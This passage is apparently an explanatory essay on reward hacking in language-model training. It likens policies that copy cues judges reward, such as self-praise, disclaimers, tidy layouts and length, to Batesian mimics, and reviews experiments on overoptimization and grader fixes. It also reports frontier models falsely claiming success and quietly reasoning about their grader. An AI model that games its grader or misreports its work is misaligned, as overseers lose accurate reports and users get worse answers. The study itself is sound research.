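The prediction about losses from bad answers follows from the acceptance rule. In the earlier example, a laid-out answer stops being worth accepting when the share of wrong answers with the layout passes 1.2 divided by *C*/*B*, where *C* is the loss from a bad answer and *B* is the gain from a good one. That share is 60% when *C*/*B* is 2 and 30% when it is 4. When *C* and *B* are equal, accepting is always worthwhile. Goodhart's law describes only the weakening link between layout and quality, which is the same for graders at all three ratios. But the acceptance rule comes from general decision theory, and John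 and colleagues also mention tolerance for error as a constraint on proxy failure. If the prediction succeeded, it would show that Goodhart's law is incomplete on its own, not that mimicry theory is the only way to complete it.

The harm to right answers should come in two stages. While graders trust the layout, right answers without it score below average, and training makes them rarer. McCoy and Haig describe the same effect in mate choice, where high-quality males that do not exaggerate lose their advantage. Once graders stop trusting the layout, right answers that have it score lower too. With a frozen grader, only the first stage can occur. Because closer checking could also prevent the second stage, a test would have to rule out closer checking as the explanation.

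A test of recovery has to measure both how informative the layout is and how much graders trust it. If fewer wrong answers have the layout, it necessarily becomes more informative, whether or not anyone notices. The prediction to test is that graders will respond by trusting it more. They may do so slowly if they have stopped examining laid-out answers, so experimenters should keep telling them which answers were right. If the treadmill applies, graders may instead go on rewarding an uninformative cue because everyone else does, and there would be no loss of trust to recover from.

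The last prediction, about the order of copying, can also apply to frozen graders. Suppose the layout is four times as common in right answers as in wrong ones, and a confident tone is 1.5 times as common. A well-calibrated grader would give them bonuses of about 1.39 and 0.41, the logarithms of those ratios. Under the replicator equation, the odds that a wrong answer has the layout would then grow about 3.4 times as fast as the odds that it has the tone. However, a real grader may give a weak cue too large a bonus, and the policy responds to the bonus rather than to how informative the cue is. An experiment would therefore have to measure each cue's bonus, validity and starting frequency, along with any penalty for producing it.

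## What happens to a cue when a model is trained against a fixed grader

Mimicry theory predicts that imitation will continue unchecked when the receiver cannot learn. Frozen reward models and LLM judges that apply the same rubric throughout training are such receivers. Researchers have trained policies against both and tracked how the answers changed by comparing the proxy reward with a reference score, a stronger or independent measure of quality that they keep out of training.

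### A rising score and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell.

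The researchers optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the best. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The reference score then followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

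Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it declines. Under best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β, even though the proxy reward is higher than ever. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further before quality fell. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

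Simple noise in the grader would not produce such a fall. Suppose the proxy reward is quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy reward but does not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, which applies, for example, when a policy's answers become far longer than any the reward model was trained on.

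Two other results bear on how far imitation goes. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made the policy stop sooner but did not improve quality at any given distance from that model, so it worked much like ending training early. A policy with 6 billion parameters also reached its peak quality at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. The researchers tried only these two sizes and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a grader.

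*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to their results. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can usefully optimise against a reward model trained on *M* comparisons. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

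$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and may do harm. More data helps only slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which doubles the useful distance but raises the gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reference model closely. A better-informed grader that stays fixed therefore delays the point at which training stops improving the answers, but does not remove it.

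Rubrics do not prevent the decline either. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they also used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

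Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias would always score too high or too low, but this would not make one curve fall while the other rises. A bias that changed with the answers could. They suspect that the policy exploits criteria that appear in many rubrics, such as "well-organized". A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion on every question, whatever the answer says. Late in training, the policy's answers had indeed become less varied and more like templates.

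### What a weak judge rewards

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined which rubric criteria a judge wrongly credits. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the judges' verdicts with those of a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

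Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions and looked for criteria that the training judge had newly credited. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test question, and *w* is the criterion's weight in the rubric. *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Otherwise each is 0. The rate is 0 when each new credit is accepted by at least one panel member, and 1 when all three members reject every new credit.

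| Training judge and field | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training | Growth in answer length | Change in overall quality, judged without a rubric (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Weak, science | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Strong, medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
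| Strong, science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, about two in three new credits were for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. The researchers repeated this run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these policies higher scores, but their exploitation rate still began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

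The rise alone does not show that the policy became better at fooling the judge. Once a policy meets the easier criteria, more of its new credits have to come from criteria it cannot meet. Some new credits may also come from an inconsistent judge that grades similar answers differently at different times. But a separate test supports the conclusion that quality fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that.

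The two judges differed much less in accuracy on a fixed set of answers than in how much a policy exploited them when it was learning from them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts, using a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel members.

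The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds. One criterion, for example, requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. Partial matches made up 36% of the errors. Here, a judge might credit an answer that mentions the increase but not the dilution. Another 35% were inferences, where a judge might infer the statement from a general discussion of anaemia in pregnancy that never states it. The remaining 29% were imprecise matches, where a judge could accept a vague remark that blood volume changes.

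In each case the answer is close to what the rubric requires but lacks the substance, much like the crude mimics that predators leave alone. The mix of errors hardly changed during training, and the strong judge made the same kinds of error about a seventh as often. The policy therefore seems to have produced more near misses of every kind, rather than switching from exploiting one weakness in the judge to exploiting another.

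The weak judge's score rose almost to the end of training, so it didn't show that quality had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. In all four runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, without paying for a stronger judge.

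### Answers that satisfy the rubric but are worse overall

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward a copied cue. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers from before and after the strong-judge medical run. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

| Average rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
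|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers trace the disagreement to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was for including things such as facts, lists, disclaimers and formatting, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding something unwanted. It is much easier for rubric writers to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

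Answers that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims than other answers to the same question, but the share of claims that were false did not change noticeably. Most of the added errors may therefore have come from making more claims, not from taking less care with each one. These are correlations, and the researchers did not train a policy on a rubric with more weight on avoiding errors to see whether its answers stayed shorter.

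In this case the judge correctly detected the disclaimer or the list, but these features had become a poor guide to whether the answer was good. A more accurate judge can make fewer mistakes about whether a cue is present, but it can't correct a rubric that gives the cue the wrong weight.

The preference for the earlier model also depends on how the researchers instructed the panel. Even without the rubric, the panel had to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the earlier model's shorter answers, and the figure of 78.4% might have been lower without it.

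### Planting known cues in a judge

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it is difficult to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias of their own. Their proxy reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

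where *J*_clean is an LLM judge's ordinary score, between 0 and 1, and *b* is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 if it does not. Since the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to collect the bonus at the expense of quality.

The researchers used four kinds of feature: particular words or stock phrases, a warm closing remark, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. The self-praise included statements that the answer met all the requirements, similar to the claim of checking in the factorial example. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, once for each feature on each of two task sets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, for a total of eight runs. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows instructions.

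They counted hacking as starting at the first step where the bonus added noticeably to the average reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. Any thresholds for "noticeably" and "common" are somewhat arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations and used the step that came up most often.

They also calculated an odds ratio for each feature from the first 60 steps, before hacking began. If *a* is the share of good answers that have the feature and *b* now stands for the share of bad ones, as in the earlier examples, the odds ratio is

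$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

An answer counts as good here if its clean score is above 0.5. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in other answers, so it is a valid cue. For a rare feature, the odds ratio is close to *a*/*b*, the ratio in the acceptance rule.

| Feature | Tasks | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing remark | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
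| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Warm closing remark | VerInstruct | not reported | none |
| Three-part format | HealthBench | not reported | none |

In the six runs with hacking, the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or levelled off. The harm also appeared in separate tests. A policy trained on HealthBench without a bonus scored 47.4 on that benchmark, up from 42.8 before training, while one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1. On a test of instruction following, the self-praise bonus lowered the score from 33.3 to 23.7. Bonuses for the other features lowered the corresponding scores by 3 to 6 points.

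The policy learned to praise its own answers even though good answers contained such praise less often than bad ones, which made self-praise a reversed cue. The judge kept rewarding it, whereas a bird that learned from experience would come to avoid such a cue.

### Which cues a policy copies first

Mimicry theory and the replicator equation together predict that wrong answers will first acquire the cues that are valid and easy to produce. The experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues seems at first to support the prediction about validity. Features with lower odds ratios generally took longer to exploit, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across the six runs.

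The mechanism, however, differs from the predicted one, which depends on a well-calibrated grader giving valid cues a larger bonus. In this experiment, every feature earned the same bonus of 0.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training on the clean score makes any feature that tends to accompany good answers more common, so the policy collects the bonus sooner. If a feature mostly accompanies bad answers, training on the clean score makes it less common until the bonus outweighs this effect.

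The evidence for this is weaker than the six runs suggest. The researchers repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that features with lower odds ratios still took longer to exploit. Their own figures contradict this in both cases:

| Bonus | Particular words, HealthBench: odds ratio | Onset | Three-part format, VerInstruct: odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
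| 0.3 | 0.79 | 133 | 0.88 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 91 | 0.86 | 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 70 | 0.95 | 262 |

With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the particular words had the lower odds ratio but still took hold much sooner. The evidence that validity had an effect therefore comes mainly from self-praise, which had by far the lowest odds ratios and the latest onsets.

How common each feature was at the start could also explain these results. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy failed to exploit two of the features because it seldom produced them on those tasks. Ordinary gradient ascent spreads rare features slowly, so if self-praise was rare at first, its rarity alone might explain its late onset.

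The prediction about easily produced cues fared somewhat better. To measure how hard each feature was to produce, the researchers asked the untrained model for it 300 times. The model produced particular words every time, a warm closing remark 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the three-part format only 66% of the time. The format also spread much more slowly once it had begun to spread. Its frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whereas the stock phrase on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. But the format was the only difficult feature, and hacking appeared in only one of its two settings. Ease of production also did not determine when hacking began, since it began last for self-praise, which was easy to produce.

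Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the number of steps the stock phrase took to reach 20% from 139 to 80, but made almost no difference for the format. The training method, GRPO, may partly explain why the larger bonus didn't have more effect. It divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which cancels much of the effect of a larger bonus when the bonus causes most of the spread.

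The medical rubrics studied by Mahmoud and colleagues offer a rougher comparison. In the strong-judge run, the share of disclaimer criteria the policy met rose from 26% to 60%. For criteria that required a specific fact, the share rose only from 21% to 34%, although facts carried almost six times as much weight in the rubrics. A policy can add the same disclaimer to many answers, but it has to get each fact right separately. Style criteria fit this pattern less well. They also seem easy to meet, but their share rose by less than six percentage points, from a higher starting level of 54%.

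None of the experiments produced the stable mixture that mimicry theory predicts when receivers learn. The exploitation rate under the weak judge leveled off but remained high, and the judge kept rewarding answers that the panel rejected throughout. This agrees with the theory, since the graders were fixed, but Goodhart's law also predicts it. An otherwise identical run in which the grader learned from its mistakes would be the most informative comparison.

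Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh labels at *k* evenly spaced points would add β*d* log *k* to the final quality. They did not test this calculation, and it does not cover whether the policy would shift to other cues after each correction.

All these results come from fairly small policies, with at most 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each condition, so some differences between runs may be due to chance. Wang, Hao and colleagues worked mainly with a single 4-billion-parameter model. The reference scores also came from AI models, which may share the graders' blind spots. In the experiment with planted cues, two of the researchers compared the clean judge's grades with their own at 24 randomly chosen training steps. The average difference was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is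 reassuring, but the sample was small.

### False claims of success by frontier models

Much of the public evidence about the most capable models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. These reports describe some models that claim more success or certainty than is justified. This is evidence that the behaviour exists, but to link it to copied cues, we would need to know how graders scored such claims during training.

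Anthropic (2026) published a system card in June for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an analysis of the card, reports that the card draws on 886 sessions of real use within the company and describes six recurring kinds of failure. Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

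The same card also reports fewer dishonest summaries of coding work. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's review, cites a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. So a more capable model need not falsely report success more often. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, likewise reports that the model made far fewer misleading claims about its own actions. But the model occasionally reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work without showing this in its written reasoning. A model can therefore become more honest in its reports while still taking account of its grader.

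Progress has not been uniform. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied when a developer instructed it to assert something it knew to be false, which is a different failure from volunteering a false claim of success. The system card for Claude Opus 5 is closer to the problem of a confident tone. It reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model answered confidently although it was unsure.

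## Whether correcting the grader ends the exploitation or moves it

A policy can exploit a grader that never changes indefinitely, so developers often change the grader. They can remove a cue from the score, retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers, or vary the rubric during training. The policy then adapts to the corrected grader, which may need correcting again. Biologists call this kind of sequence an arms race, and their models differ on how it ends.

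### Arms races between mimics and originals

Harmless mimics make a warning less reliable, so the harmful prey they copy should gain by looking different from them. Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt (2009), in *Warning Signals Evolve to Disengage Batesian Mimics*, examined this idea in a model that allowed for both mimicry and signals of varying visibility, and the harmful prey did evolve to look distinct. Some stayed camouflaged while still differing from the mimics, especially when appearance could vary in several respects at once. Others became conspicuous, which happened readily when there were more ways to stand out from the background than to match it. More harmful prey became more conspicuous.

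According to the more usual explanation for bright warning colours, which Sherratt and Beatty (2003) describe in *The Evolution of Warning Signals as Reliable Indicators of Prey Defense*, predators more easily learn to avoid conspicuous prey. Under either explanation, the surviving signals are ones predators can use. But predators do not always use the most reliable signal available. In experiments described in *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity*, subjects acting as predators could use a reliable trait or an unreliable one, and they relied more on the unreliable trait as the number of kinds of prey grew. A grader who sees many kinds of answer may likewise rely on a rough cue such as layout.

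*Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (Dixit, Lund and colleagues, 2023) measured an arms race between two wild birds in Zambia. The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in the nests of the tawny-flanked prinia, which throws out eggs that look unlike its own. The prinia is the receiver, and its own eggs are the originals. The study compared photographs of 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns, so finches should gain by laying more complex eggs, and prinias by laying eggs that are more complex still. Complexity rose over the period, but the finches' imitation got no detectably better. A statistical classifier using complexity alone identified the species of 72% of the eggs from before 2003 and 70% of those from 2012 onwards.

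The finches' eggs seem to have changed somewhat faster than the prinias', though the difference was not statistically significant. The data fit a stalemate, but they do not rule out slow progress by the mimics.

Norrström, Getz and Holmgren (2007), in *Coevolution of exploiter specialization and victim mimicry can be cyclic and saltational*, simulated a repeating cycle of mimicry and escape. Their prey had two visible traits, and small neural networks represented the consumers. For long periods, defended prey evolved new appearances and undefended prey evolved to resemble them, while consumers could still tell the two apart. This chase ended when the defended prey reached the edge of the range of possible appearances or became trapped between two mimics. Consumers could then no longer tell defended from undefended prey, and within some hundreds of generations they lost the ability to discriminate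 at all. Eventually a few defended prey happened to acquire a distinctive appearance, and the chase began again. Norrström and colleagues note that defended prey have more room to escape when more traits can vary.

Originals may also fail to escape their mimics. *Variation in wing pattern and palatability in a female-limited polymorphic mimicry system* gives two reasons: mimics probably evolve faster, and predators attack originals that depart from the familiar warning. How fast each side evolves depends on how strongly selection acts on it. According to the "life–dinner principle", selection acts more strongly on prey, because a predator that fails loses only a meal. According to the "rare-enemy principle", it acts more strongly on predators when they are so rare that most prey never meet one. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* combines the two principles in mathematical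 models and finds that abundant prey can easily make selection stronger on the predators.

In AI training, the policy usually changes much faster than the grader. Competent answers also can't diverge from poor ones on their own, because the same policy writes both. They can become distinct only if the grader starts to reward something that is hard to copy in a poor answer. The people who maintain the grader therefore have to keep pace with the policy.

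### Removing one cue from the score

Long answers often score well whether or not they are better, so many developers have tried to stop graders from rewarding length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else changes when they do. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against a fixed reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

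$$\tilde R = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here *R*_RM is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers did four training runs at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the policy | 0.80 | 0.84 |
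| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without a penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

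Stated confidence became more common and less informative, as mimicry theory predicts for a copied cue. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. Expressions of doubt add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score answers without them as more confident. This is plausible, but confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so the policy's answers must have changed in other ways too. Shorter answers may have left out steps that helped the policy find the right answer. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model.

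A simplified example with two cues shows how the pressure can move. Suppose that length and confidence both vary normally in the starting policy's answers, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The grader gives *g*_L points per unit of length and *g*_C per unit of confidence. If the penalty for drifting from the starting policy has β = 1, the best policy changes the averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = g_L + \rho\,g_C \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = g_C + \rho\,g_L$$

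Each cue therefore depends on the bonuses for both. The table compares a grader that gives one point for each cue with a corrected grader that ignores length.

| Correlation in the starting policy's answers | Change in length before and after the correction | Change in confidence before and after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5, then −0.5 | +0.5, then +1.0 |
| 0 | +1.0, then 0 | +1.0, then +1.0 |
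| +0.5 | +1.5, then +0.5 | +1.5, then +1.0 |

A negative correlation means that longer answers tend to hedge, so the bonus for length limited the rise in confidence. Removing that bonus doubles the rise, even though the bonus for confidence is unchanged. Penalizing length by one point per unit would increase the rise to 1.5. If confident answers tend to be longer, the correction instead reduces both cues.

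### Why tests on old answers miss the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a stored set of answers. In the example, they would find that the score no longer depends on length but still depends on confidence as much as before. The result would be the same for all three rows of the table, because they share the same grader and stored answers. The rows differ only in the policy the developers are about to train, so no test on the stored answers can distinguish them.

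Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They keep the grader, the correction and the stored answers fixed and change only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the correction can succeed, succeed but increase another misleading cue, replace one misleading cue with another, or make the answers worse. Every test on the stored answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if the testers know each answer's true quality. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not distinguish the cases.

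The alternative is to train one policy with the correction and one without it, and compare their answers. The comparison has to cover true quality and any other cues that do not themselves improve an answer.

| Quality after the correction | Other misleading cues unchanged | Another misleading cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | success | success with a side effect |
| The same | no effect | substitution |
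| Worse | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this information is enough to tell the outcomes apart. They recommend using at least two unrelated starting policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Testers can sometimes skip a full training run and instead let the corrected grader choose the best of several answers. But the guarantee applies only to the cues that testers measure, and the policy may still exploit others.

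Sycophancy is on the list partly because it is related to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to posts by Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, though it did not change significantly in the training experiment.

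The researchers also retested two published remedies for length bias on five reward models. One remedy cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a set of general questions. But a reward model can show no correlation across all questions and still favour shorter or longer answers to each one. Among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models had come to favour short ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On school mathematics problems, choosing answers with one of the corrected reward models lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

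Finally, Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. Five of the remedies lowered true quality in at least one setting, including the two that the researchers retested. Another 12 works reported better answers from a trained or selected policy, but did not report enough about other cues to rule out side effects. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of a policy's answers after the correction. None of the 30 works measured the resulting policy's confidence. The published results for the last 25 therefore cannot establish success, but the survey does not show that most remedies fail, since some of those 25 may have worked as intended.

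### Retraining the reward model

Developers can collect new judgements of the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model on them, instead of removing one cue by hand. This is the closest equivalent in training to a bird that learns from its mistakes. If the policy has learned to add numbered steps to wrong answers, the new data will include many such answers, and the reward model can learn that the steps are weak evidence that an answer is correct.

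In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of human labellers, marked the better answer in each pair. They then trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and optimised the policy against it. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times.

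Retraining helped considerably. In the first round, the reference score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive over the same distance, and the small reward model's scores were much closer to the reference. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Gao and colleagues' calculation about retraining also implies that each round adds less than the one before, but it assumes one continuous training run, whereas the most successful version here restarted the policy each round.

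Keeping all the earlier judgements worked better than using only the latest ones. The results suggest that the larger quantity of data mattered more than any benefit from keeping examples of exploits that the policy had since abandoned. A sample drawn from all the rounds, but no larger than one round's data, did only slightly better than the latest data alone. Combining the old reward models worked less well than combining the data when the models were small, but almost as well when they were larger.

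Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable approach. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, it often could not recover from earlier exploitation, and its average reference score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better grader may therefore fail to correct a policy whose answers have lost much of their variety and rarely include the ones it should now learn from. Developers can avoid this by returning to an earlier version of the policy, an option that has no equivalent in nature.

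Exploitation shrank, but some remained after four rounds in every version. Wolf and colleagues measured it by comparing the two reward models' scores, not by tracking particular cues, so their results don't show whether the remaining exploitation involved the same cues as before.

### Varying the rubric at random

Rubric Dropout uses fewer resources to keep the grader changing. At every training step, Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria and scored all the answers to the same question on the criteria that remained. A tidy summary earned points for being "well-organized" only when that criterion was in use. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, when the original method had already begun to do harm.

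| Subject and policy size | Full rubric | 30% left out | 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped almost entirely by slowing the decline in scores, since peak scores were similar with and without it. In science, the largest policy lost 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. The advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues extended training to two passes through the data. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using the full rubric, perhaps because too few remained to cover everything that mattered.

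Dropout does not make the judge better at recognising a bad answer. If every criterion has the same chance of being left out, their relative rewards stay the same on average, so the model still gains reward from an exploit. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added randomness slows the learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion more than it slows general improvement, though they present this only as an intuition.

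A trick can also survive if several criteria reward it. When two criteria reward much the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are missing only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried leaving out similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at every policy size. By contrast, a published method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers did worse than the unchanged rubric, averaging 27.0 in medicine compared with 28.2, possibly because it put more weight on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

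### Rewriting the rubric for each set of answers

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a method that changes the judge's criteria. The policy writes several answers to a question. A second model, the generator, reads them and writes a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria that distinguish them. A third model, the verifier, applies the criteria to each answer. The developers train the policy and the generator in turn but leave the verifier unchanged.

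The generator earns a reward for criteria that some of the policy's current answers meet and others don't. If a share *v* of the answers meet a criterion, it adds *v*(1 − *v*), multiplied by its weight, to the reward. Before weighting, a criterion that half the answers meet adds 0.25, one that 90% meet adds 0.09, and one that all of them meet adds nothing. The generator therefore earns nothing by checking for a layout that has spread to every answer. This resembles negative frequency dependence, except that the reward depends on how common the layout is among all the answers, not on how many of the wrong ones have it.

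A superficial difference can separate answers just as well as an important one, so the generator's training also tests whether its criteria put a set of already ranked answers in the right order. On six tests of judgement, the full method averaged 58.1, compared with 56.9 without the ranked answers and 52.7 without the reward for separating current answers.

| Policy with 8 billion parameters | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
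|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Trained with fixed rubrics | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| Trained with DynamicRubric | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

These results are impressive because the fixed rubrics came from a generator with 235 billion parameters, while DynamicRubric's generator had only 8 billion. But the generator of the fixed rubrics also never saw the answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the grader. To isolate it, the developers trained for one round, then continued with either the old generator or one updated on the new policy's answers. The updated generator led to larger gains on all four benchmarks.

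Another AI model judged the answers in these benchmarks, so some of the gain could reflect biases that AI graders share. The gains were also consistent with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The developers did not report whether quality eventually peaks and falls, as it does with fixed rubrics. The verifier also does not change, so a policy could learn which unmet criteria the verifier tends to accept as met.

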